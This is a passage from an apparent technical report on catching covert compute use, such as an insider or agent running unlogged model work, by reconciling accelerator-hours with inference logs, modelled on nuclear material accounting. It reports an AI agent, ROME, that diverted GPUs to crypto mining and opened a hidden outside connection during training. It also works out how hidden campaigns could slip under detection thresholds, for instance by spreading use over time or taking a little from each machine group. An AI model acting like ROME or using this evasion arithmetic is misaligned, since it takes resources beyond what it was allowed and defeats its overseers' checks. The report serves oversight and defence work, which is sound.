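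The complete system exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits per second and estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Many of the parts are already on the market. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. A company that suspects an insider could start with equipment like this, because most of the design's complexity comes from having to satisfy two sides that don't trust each other's hardware.

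## How large a hidden campaign could fit inside the residual

If an operator can't pass off a covert campaign as declared work, the campaign's hours end up in the residual, mixed with ordinary errors. Whether a verifier notices them depends on their size relative to σ, the residual's ordinary variation. As in nuclear accounting, a test with a 5% false alarm rate has at least a 95% chance of detecting a diversion only if the diversion is 3.29σ or larger.

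### From σ to accelerators

Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators, which supply 72 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month, and σ is 1% of that total, or 720,000 accelerator-hours. The smallest diversion that a monthly balance reliably detects is then

*3.29 × 720,000 = 2.37 million accelerator-hours*

That is what 3,290 accelerators supply in a month.

To convert this to tokens, the verifier can use the average rate of DeepSeek's public service over its published day of traffic, about 3.86 million output tokens per accelerator-hour. That rate includes the machines doing prefill, so it is a better guide to a whole service than the decode rate in the SGLang benchmark, which works out to about 10 million but leaves those machines out.

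| Assumed σ | Smallest reliably detectable diversion | Accelerators running all month | Output tokens at DeepSeek's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 237,000 accelerator-hours | 329 | 0.9 trillion |
| 1% | 2.37 million accelerator-hours | 3,290 | 9.1 trillion |
| 5% | 11.8 million accelerator-hours | 16,450 | 46 trillion |

At that day's pace, DeepSeek's entire service would have needed 54 days to generate 9.1 trillion tokens.

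### How large σ might be

All three values of σ are assumptions. No operator appears to have published one for a facility-wide compute balance. The nearest published figures describe parts of the problem, such as the 1–2% daily swing in Meta's training throughput that Baker and colleagues mention and the 2–8% error of software that predicts inference throughput.

The example cluster of 1,000 accelerators gives a rough idea of how such errors combine. A 2% error in the token conversion comes to 2,000 accelerator-hours, a 5% error in the research teams' declarations to 9,150, and an error of one percentage point in reserved idle time to 6,000. If errors of this size are typical and independent, then

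*σ = √(2,000² + 9,150² + 6,000²) ≈ 11,100 accelerator-hours*

This is 1.5% of the cluster's 720,000 hours. Halving the conversion error would hardly change σ, but halving the research teams' error would reduce it to 1.1%. The inputs are illustrative, but they suggest that a σ of 1% is plausible and that 0.1% would require exceptionally good bookkeeping.

On the example cluster, the engineer's 28,800 hours are about 2.6σ and have an 83% chance of setting off the alarm. In the fleet of 100,000, where σ is 1%, the chance is 5.4%, compared with 5% if the engineer had done nothing.

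### From tokens to accelerator-hours

The calculation also works in reverse, starting from the number of tokens a campaign needs. At DeepSeek's rate:

| Output tokens | Accelerator-hours | Share of a month on 100,000 accelerators | Share of a month on 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 26 | 0.00004% | 0.004% |
| 10 billion | 2,600 | 0.004% | 0.36% |
| 1 trillion | 259,000 | 0.36% | 36% |

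With σ at 1%, generating a trillion tokens on the large fleet would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only 10%. Generating ten billion tokens on 1,000 accelerators would have the same effect. A trillion tokens would take up more than a third of the smaller fleet, which would be too much to hide even with σ at 5%.

These figures assume that the hidden work resembles DeepSeek's traffic in early 2025, which had about 3.6 input tokens for each output token. Agents use far more input per output token. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* describes recorded coding sessions in which the median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, a ratio of about 320 to one. Most of that input is cached, but it still takes some machine time.

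Newer models are also larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports 8,047 tokens per second for each GB300 chip on the coding-agent test. This rate appears to include input tokens, because SemiAnalysis uses it to calculate a price per million total tokens. If 0.31% of the tokens are output, as in the median request, each chip generates about 90,000 output tokens an hour, 43 times fewer than in DeepSeek's service. This estimate could be far off, because a few very long answers would raise the output share.

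The same method gives a wide range for 10 billion output tokens:

| Model and setting | Output tokens per accelerator-hour | Accelerator-hours for 10 billion | Accelerators running all month |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, public service | 3,860,000 | 2,600 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents, 100 tokens/s per user | 734,000 | 13,600 | 19 |
| Kimi K3, coding agents, 50 tokens/s per user | 90,000 | 111,000 | 154 |
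| GLM-5, one request at a time | 64,000 | 156,000 | 216 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents, 200 tokens/s per user | 34,000 | 295,000 | 410 |

The two rows for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, use rates from SemiAnalysis for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the Kimi K3 rate, a trillion output tokens would need 11 million accelerator-hours. That is 15% of the large fleet's monthly accelerator-hours, so a balance with a σ of 1% would almost certainly reveal it.

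The GLM-5 row is the closest match to an engineer running a private copy. SemiAnalysis tested software that serves one request at a time on eight B200 chips, with about eight input tokens per output token. It processed 160 tokens per second per chip, of which about 18 were output. A private copy used this way takes about 60 times as many accelerator-hours per output token as DeepSeek's service. Someone who slips unlogged requests into the official service's batches avoids this extra accelerator time.

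A hidden campaign that would be obvious on a company's old hardware could be small on its new hardware, because newer systems process more tokens with the same power. According to NVIDIA, GB300 systems process up to 80 times as many Kimi K3 tokens per megawatt as H200 systems, and the newer Vera Rubin processes up to 30 times as many as GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro at high speeds. These figures are the vendor's best cases, and they are per megawatt rather than per chip.

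### Campaigns of known size

None of the documented uses below was covert, but they show how much computing serious work can take.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks on cryptographic algorithms developed by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One attack roughly halves the effective key size of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Several copies of the model worked on it for about 60 hours with occasional human guidance, which cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

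Anthropic gives no token count for HAWK, so this estimate uses its cost instead. DeepSeek's overview, as reposted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, priced the company's own chips at $2 an hour each. At that price, $100,000 would rent 50,000 accelerator-hours, or 833 accelerators for 60 hours or 69 for a month. The true number of accelerator-hours is probably lower, because customer prices normally cover more than the chips and newer chips cost more to rent.

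The other attack was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. It cost about the same, and the model generated a billion output tokens. Those tokens would take 259 accelerator-hours at DeepSeek's rate and about 11,000 at the Kimi K3 rate. The cost again suggests up to 50,000. The 11,000 figure seems the most realistic because agents did the work, but no public information shows which chips they used or how fast they ran.

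The AES work also needed very little human involvement. Over one three-day period, the model produced several hundred million tokens in response to three substantive prompts from a researcher. If a hidden campaign were run this way, few colleagues might be in a position to notice it.

Cyberattacks can need even less computing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. The network had no active defenders, so attacking a real target could take more tokens. AISI capped narrower tasks at 2.5 million or 50 million tokens.

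AISI counts total tokens, most of which are probably input. At the Kimi K3 rate, one 100-million-token attempt takes about 3.5 accelerator-hours. Price gives a higher estimate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts an attempt at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, enough to rent about 43 accelerator-hours at $2 each. The same number of tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so price is a very rough guide to compute.

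Token counts alone wouldn't make such an attack stand out either. SemiAnalysis chose its coding sessions from a collection of 613 billion tokens in 8,271 sessions, according to its *AgentX Methodology*. Sessions in that collection average 74 million tokens, not far below AISI's budget for attacking a whole network.

A campaign could be much larger, such as 10,000 agents working all month. Atlas Cloud's repost gives DeepSeek's average output speed as 20–22 tokens per second. If each agent wrote continuously at 21 tokens per second, the campaign would generate 544 billion tokens. At DeepSeek's rate per accelerator, this would occupy 196 accelerators and give only a 7% chance of an alarm in the fleet of 100,000. At the Kimi K3 rate, it would occupy about 8,400 accelerators, and an alarm would be almost certain.

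Agents also wait for tools to finish. If they spent nine-tenths of their time waiting, the higher figure would fall to 840 accelerators and the chance of an alarm to 21%. To judge whether 10,000 agents could hide, an auditor therefore needs to know how much they read and how much of their time they spend waiting.

The last column below gives the largest group of accelerators whose monthly balance would reliably reveal each campaign, with σ at 1%:

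| Campaign | Accelerator-hours | Share of a month on 100,000 accelerators | Largest group that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network | 35–425 | 0.00005–0.0006% | 1–18 |
| Attack on weakened AES | 259–50,000 | 0.0004–0.07% | 11–2,100 |
| Attack on HAWK | Up to 50,000 | Up to 0.07% | Up to 2,100 |
| The engineer's forty accelerators | 28,800 | 0.04% | 1,200 |
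| 10,000 agents writing continuously | 141,000–6 million | 0.2–8.4% | 6,000 to more than 100,000 |

Reducing the amount of work that can be hidden might also lower its chances of success less than one would hope. AISI found that success rates on its cyber tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. Cutting σ from 1% to 0.1% makes the largest campaign that can hide ten times smaller, which is 3.3 halvings. If each halving lowered the success rate by five points, the total drop would be about 17 points. The pattern may not hold for other kinds of work, or for budgets far beyond those AISI tested.

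### Watching for longer

Suppose the company closes its balance every day instead, and each day's σ is 1% of that day's 2.4 million accelerator-hours, or 24,000. If the daily errors are independent, they partly cancel, so σ over 30 days is 24,000 × √30, or about 131,000 accelerator-hours, which is 0.18% of the month's total.

A constant bias of 1% stays at 1%, and other errors could last for a week or so, perhaps until the next software update:

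| How long each 1% error lasts | σ over 30 days | Accelerators that a monthly balance reliably detects |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.18% | 600 |
| One week | 0.48% | 1,590 |
| The whole month | 1% | 3,290 |

A verifier can remove a constant bias by comparing one month's residual with another's. If the remaining daily errors are independent, the difference between two months has a σ of 0.26%, so the comparison would reliably reveal a new campaign on 850 accelerators. It would miss a campaign that ran at the same level in both months. A software update between the two months could look like a campaign starting or ending.

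Longer observation is most useful against a campaign that never stops. Someone who needs only a fixed amount of computing can make it harder to detect by spreading it out. For example, if daily errors are independent and 1% each, a monthly balance has a 95% chance of detecting a campaign that uses 432,000 accelerator-hours in a month. If the same campaign runs evenly over a year, a balance for the whole year has only a 24% chance, because errors add up to more accelerator-hours over a year than over a month. However, the slower campaign has to avoid every other kind of discovery for that year, and its results may come too late to be useful.

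A short burst is easier to detect in a balance that covers only the days when it happened. If the HAWK work used 50,000 accelerator-hours in 60 hours, a balance for just those 60 hours would have a 37% chance of detecting it, compared with 10% for a balance covering the month. But the verifier wouldn't know which days to choose, and testing every possible window would require a higher threshold to avoid frequent false alarms.

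### Drawing a smaller boundary

A company may not need its most capable model on most of its machines. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators hold the model's weights, the company can compare compute use with logged inference for those 1,000 separately. The engineer's 28,800 accelerator-hours are 0.04% of the whole fleet's hours for the month but 4% of the smaller group's. With σ at 1% in both cases, the chance of an alarm rises from 5.4% to 99%.

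The percentage error may be larger in a small group, because independent errors on different machines have less chance to cancel. In the extreme case, where all the fleet's errors are independent, a σ of 1% for 100,000 accelerators implies 10% for 1,000. The smallest reliably detectable campaign in the group would then use 329 accelerators, or 33 if σ stayed at 1%. Both are far below the 3,290 for the whole fleet.

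If a company divided its fleet into 100 such groups, a 5% false-alarm rate in each would produce an average of five false alarms a month. To keep the monthly chance of any false alarm across the fleet at 5%, the company would have to raise each group's threshold from 1.645σ to about 3.28σ. With σ at 1%, the smallest reliably detectable campaign in a group would then use 49 accelerators instead of 33.

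Someone who knew the group boundaries could take ten accelerators from each group, or 1,000 in all. Each group would lose only 1σ, so the verifier should also sum the residuals across groups. If the groups' errors are independent, the total has a σ of 0.1%, and the 10σ loss is obvious. If every group uses the same faulty conversion factor, σ for the total is still 1%, and the chance of an alarm is only 26%.

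A smaller boundary also works only if the weights stay inside it, because the engineer could copy the model to machines that the balance doesn't cover. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, for example, take up 1.4 terabytes in a 4-bit format, so the weights alone would need at least 18 H100s. Moving that much data would be conspicuous if the company recorded traffic between groups of machines, but the accelerator-hours inside the boundary wouldn't reveal it.

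### Testing the margin-of-error argument

Baker and colleagues expect that small deployments could hide in the margins of error of power meters and similar sensors, and the campaigns above support this for a large fleet. With σ at 1% on 100,000 accelerators, the chance of an alarm would be below 6% for each of the AISI attempts, both cryptographic attacks and the engineer's campaign. Reliably detecting the AES work, which used 11,000 accelerator-hours, would require a σ of about 0.005%.

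Even some deployments that Baker and colleagues count as large could go undetected. Their minimum is about 2,000 chips for two months. In a fleet of 100,000 chips with a constant error of 1%, that is 2σ and has a 64% chance of raising an alarm. Detecting it reliably would require a σ of about 0.6%. A balance that relied on power readings alone could do worse, since the lowest β that *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives for an A100 is 5.9% of the chip's capacity, well above 3.29%.

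Baker and colleagues also say it may be practical to oversee only much larger operations, with hundreds of thousands of chips. They consider external devices most suitable when a small undeclared share of computing is not a major concern. They expect such a share to matter less in the early years of an agreement, because a given AI capability needs less computing over time while the total supply of computing grows. On that view, the same percentage error becomes more dangerous each year.

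Their argument is weaker for a small, well-defined group of machines. On 1,000 accelerators with σ at 1%, a balance would almost certainly reveal the engineer's campaign but would still miss the attempts at AISI's network.

More precise sensors would reduce only part of the error. Baker and colleagues estimate that small error bars might require a device for every data-centre AI chip, or millions of devices. In the example cluster, however, most of σ came from research teams misstating their own work, which even a meter on every chip wouldn't correct.

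## Investigating a discrepancy and keeping the records independent

An alarm means that the residual is larger than ordinary errors usually produce, but the cause is still likely to be mundane. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a technical report on nuclear inspections, notes that anomalies and discrepancies normally have innocent causes.

Suppose the example cluster of 1,000 accelerators closes a month with a residual of 34,000 accelerator-hours. With σ at 11,100, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a threshold of about 18,300, so the alarm goes off. The investigators' first checks might go like this:

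| Finding | Hours explained | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Residual at the alarm | – | 34,000 |
| Clocks in different time zones | 3,000 | 31,000 |
| Tests that a research team forgot to declare | 11,000 | 20,000 |
| Training repeated after crashes | 4,000 | 16,000 |

The investigators should first copy the scheduler history, service log and meter readings somewhere nobody under suspicion can change them. They should then redo the arithmetic and check the meters and clocks. If the scheduler uses California time and the service log uses universal time, the log for a given month will omit the last eight hours of the scheduler's month and include the eight hours before it began. The mismatch could reach 8,000 accelerator-hours if the cluster was full in one of those periods and idle in the other.

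Next, investigators match each job in the scheduler to log entries or a research team's declaration, which reveals the forgotten tests. Crashes and other known causes of residuals explain a little more of the discrepancy.

The investigators should keep the case open even though the remaining 16,000 hours are below the original threshold. Most of σ came from research teams misstating their work, and the investigators have just corrected those statements. With that error removed, σ falls to about 6,300 hours and the threshold to 10,400, so the remainder is about 2.5σ, which is above the new threshold. The investigators should also look for work that teams overstated. If they search only for missing declarations, they will find some in almost any month, and the residual will shrink whether or not someone is hiding a run.

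Knowing which accelerators the remaining hours fall on helps explain the discrepancy. If 16,000 hours are spread evenly across 1,000 accelerators, each accounts for 16, which suggests a faulty conversion factor. If they all fall on five servers listed as idle, those forty accelerators were busy for 400 hours each, and somebody probably ran unlogged work on them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Format and Content Acceptance Criteria for the Material Control and Accounting* (1995) says of plutonium that detecting a loss promptly and narrowing down its location both make an alarm easier to resolve.

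If someone says that the five servers were running a test, the investigators can ask for the prompts and outputs and re-run a sample. They should also secure the records and then separately interview the people with access to those servers. Baker and colleagues regard interviews as simple and well precedented, but interviews are less useful the better the people involved can lie.

### When to escalate

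The Code of Federal Regulations' *Alarm resolution* requires operators of American nuclear plants that hold large amounts of weapons-usable material to find the cause of an accounting alarm within an approved time. An operator may consider the alarm resolved if a clerical or computational error clearly caused it, if the operator identifies another cause, or if the operator substantiates that no material is missing. A smaller residual does not by itself meet any of these conditions. An operator that misses the deadline must telephone the NRC within 24 hours, or on the next working day after a weekend or holiday.

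If the estimated size of a sudden loss exceeds five formula kilograms (a weighted measure, equivalent here to 2 kg of plutonium), the operator must suspend the related processing unless stopping would make the alarm harder to resolve. Continuous processes may run for another 24 hours while staff look for mistakes in the records.

The IAEA distinguishes a discrepancy, which is an inconsistency in the records or between the records and what inspectors see, from an anomaly, which might result from diversion or prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion. Possible anomalies include significant inventory differences, denial of access to inspectors, and significant departures from the agreed way of keeping records. A compute agreement could adopt the same rule so that an operator wouldn't benefit from losing logs that might reveal hidden use. If a state's explanations are inadequate, the agency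 can seek a special inspection, which may cover additional places and information, but it must consult the state first.

Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings about AI, in increasing order of severity:

- The verifier asks for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
- It investigates the suspicious site or team more intensively, for example by temporarily sampling more of its work.
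- It uses more intrusive methods, which could eventually include reading the operator's code.
- In extreme cases, it demands that some or all of the operator's clusters shut down during the investigation.
- The enforcing parties impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability.

The last response is meant to deter operators from splitting a serious violation into many ambiguous ones, much as they might take ten accelerators from each of a hundred groups. It also means punishing some operators who did nothing wrong, which is hard to justify unless the verifier knows its false-alarm rate.

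A shutdown is also expensive. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per accelerator-hour, one idle day costs $48,000 for 1,000 accelerators and $4.8 million for 100,000. The shutdown guarantees only that nothing is running on the declared machines at that moment. A company investigating an insider would usually do better to isolate the five suspicious servers and keep their disks.

### The burden of false alarms

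Suppose the company has 100 such groups of 1,000 accelerators and tests each one monthly. The last column of the table gives the chance of catching the engineer, whose 28,800 hours are 2.6σ in a single group:

| False-alarm rate per group | Threshold | False alarms per month | Smallest campaign found 95% of the time | Chance of catching the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645σ | 5 | 51 accelerators | 83% |
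| 1% | 2.326σ | 1 | 61 accelerators | 61% |
| 0.1% | 3.090σ | 0.1 | 73 accelerators | 31% |

If each investigation takes three working days, one person will spend most of the month on false alarms from the 5% test. Staff may also start to ignore alarms, as they did with the gauge at THORP.

A stricter threshold avoids this but misses more campaigns. The verifier can catch some of those by adding two months' residuals together. At a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, the verifier has a 42% chance of catching the engineer from one month's balance and an 81% chance from the two-month sum. This works only if the campaign continues at the same pace and the errors in the two months are independent.

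The IAEA chooses its false-alarm rate before running the tests, partly to limit how many discrepancies inspectors must investigate. A company should also choose its rate in advance, because an executive who can raise the alarm threshold after seeing the result can cancel any alarm.

No formula gives the right rate. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than figures produced by seismologists. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects similar arguments over how large an undeclared AI training run a verifier must be able to detect.

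### Three cases of unauthorised mining

Unauthorized cryptocurrency mining is a useful comparison because it also uses someone else's computers. Miners earn coins by performing huge numbers of calculations, so free access to a powerful cluster is tempting.

In 2014, someone at Harvard mined dogecoin on Odyssey, a university research cluster. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* quotes an internal email in which James Cuff, the assistant dean for research computing, described the operation as "consuming significant resources". The person permanently lost access to the facilities. The email doesn't explain how staff found the mining, and Cuff declined to comment. Staff may have noticed the heavy use, but this is a guess.

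Russia arrested scientists for mining bitcoin at a nuclear weapons lab in the closed city of Sarov. *Russia Arrests Nuclear Scientists Who Used a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (Morris, 2018) relays a BBC report that the supercomputer wasn't supposed to be connected to the internet, and that the security department received a warning when the scientists went online. Later accounts differ on which machines were involved. Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019) cites a court's press service, which described mining on unused work computers through the institute's local network, starting in May 2017. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019) reports a conviction for attempting to mine on a supercomputer.

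A defence lawyer told Russian state media that the men had written special software to avoid detection and had mined some bitcoin before they were caught. If they began in May 2017, they could have mined for up to nine months before news of the arrests in February 2018. Comparing declared activity with measured activity should help with unused machines, because any sustained work on them is unexplained.

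In the third case, no person ordered the activity. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an AI agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. During reinforcement learning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred, the team compared the times of the firewall alerts with system telemetry and training records, and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

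Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an agent that, without being asked, diverted GPU capacity to mining and in one instance opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The researchers then added tighter restrictions and changed the training.

Network monitoring exposed the mining at Sarov and during ROME's training. None of the accounts mentions anyone comparing total computing with declared work. The ROME team did match timestamps, which is much like the second stage of an alarm investigation, and the telemetry helped explain the incident after another record had revealed it.

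These cases may make network monitoring look more effective than it would be against hidden model use. Miners have to contact the outside world to collect their coins, whereas someone using a model to plan a takeover might only need to read the answers on an office screen. The public cases are also ones that somebody caught, so they provide little evidence of how often each method fails.

### Who should keep the records

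The ROME team could trust its firewall alerts partly because the agent didn't control the firewall. Agreement between records is much weaker evidence if one person can alter them all.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 2% chance that an engineer hid a run, then finds that the scheduler, telemetry and service log all agree. Assume that honest records always agree, and that an engineer who hid a run has a 10% chance of successfully falsifying any one record. If three separate teams hold the records and the attempts are independent, the chance of falsifying all three is 0.1%, and the auditor's estimate should fall from 2% to about 0.002%. If one password opens all three records, the chance of falsifying them all is still 10%, and the estimate should fall only to about 0.2%. If the engineer is the administrator and can certainly rewrite everything, the estimate should stay at 2%.

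| Arrangement | Company checking an insider | Outside body checking a company |
|---|---|---|
| Separate custody within the company | Strong against one engineer, weak against an executive who can command every team | Weak, because the company controls all the teams |
| Meters or bills from a landlord or cloud provider | Useful even when the suspect is senior | Useful if the provider is independent of the company |
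| Meters that the verifier controls | Probably more than most companies need | Strong if they resist tampering, though less precise than the company's own records |
| Outside auditors | Useful if they report to the board and collect records themselves | Weak if they see only what the company selects |
| Staff reporting channels | Useful if colleagues notice something | One of the few sources that the company's leaders don't write |

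Keeping the records in separate custody is inexpensive. In the simplest version, the machines send a copy of each record, as they produce it, to a store that the cluster's administrators can read but not change. Internal auditors would hold the keys and report directly to the board. To protect the records from a chief executive, at least one copy should be kept outside the company.

Some nuclear operators send their figures to the IAEA through a secure electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors may then arrive at short notice on a random day. An operator that wants to falsify a day's figures therefore has to do so before it knows whether inspectors will come that day. A data centre could submit a daily list of its jobs and idle machines in the same way. When the IAEA decides how much inspection a plant needs, it also considers how independent the operator is of the national body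 that keeps the accounts.

Krawec (2026) argues in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the IAEA's method works because it compares states' declarations, its own inspectors' findings and information from other sources. One AI equivalent she considers is a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand it.

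Staff can report things that no meter records, such as an instruction to label a run as a test. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement, but how well the programmes work depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. This is a serious limit here because one engineer with a capable model may need no accomplices.

### What the records could reveal

Compute records are sensitive even if they contain no prompts. Daley points out that a series of summary reports could reveal when and how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outage patterns could show how reliable a country's computing is. Whoever hands over the data also has to consider what better analysis might extract from it in ten years. Daley fears a loop in which worries about spying lead states to share less, the remaining doubt leads others to demand more access, and those demands make the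 worries worse.

His main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else it could reveal, limit how long anyone keeps the data, and let the inspected party audit what the verifier collected and disclosed. He accepts that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state. The IAEA's "managed access" is a more modest precedent. A state can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, but those arrangements can't stop inspectors from doing what they need to do to resolve an inconsistency.

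Privacy is a separate problem because re-execution needs the actual prompts, which might contain medical records or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting stored user data, keeping it in the owner's country, letting large customers hold their own logs, or deleting the data after a few days if no discrepancy appears. They estimate that storage would cost roughly 0.01% as much as inference, or less, so expense is not a significant objection.

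If the operator deleted prompts after a few days, it could not re-run most of the requests in a monthly balance to investigate a discrepancy. To avoid this, the verifier could pick a random sample of requests using only hashes, as Baker and colleagues also suggest, and the operator would store just those requests. The operator could then keep token counts and machine records for a year and delete the other prompts quickly. Baker and colleagues also consider exempting small customers from checks, but warn that these customers might not notice if a smaller model than the declared one answered their requests. Such a substitution would undermine the compute balance.

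Whoever holds the records also gains power over other people. A list of who used which model, when and for how long would help an executive watch critics on the staff or identify a whistleblower. An international verifier that could switch off clusters would have far more leverage. Baker and colleagues propose limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A company could apply the same principle to reading its records. Routine balances need only totals for each group of machines, so opening an individual's history could require an unresolved alarm and approval from two people in different departments. The system should also log each time someone opens a history.

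### What the law requires

No AI law now in force in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union appears to require developers to reconcile their compute use with inference logs. California's SB 53 is the most relevant to internal use. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer could do all this without comparing accelerator-hours with its logs.

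The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computing used for training, which doesn't help with inference. It also requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but that duty won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, the duty would cover what a system records about itself, and the engineer's private copy would have no such log.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. RAISE mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An unexplained residual probably wouldn't count as an incident until someone found its cause. The Illinois law may be more useful here because it will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's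 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If a developer promised a monthly compute balance in its safety framework, an auditor would have good reason to ask for the results and the file on every alarm.
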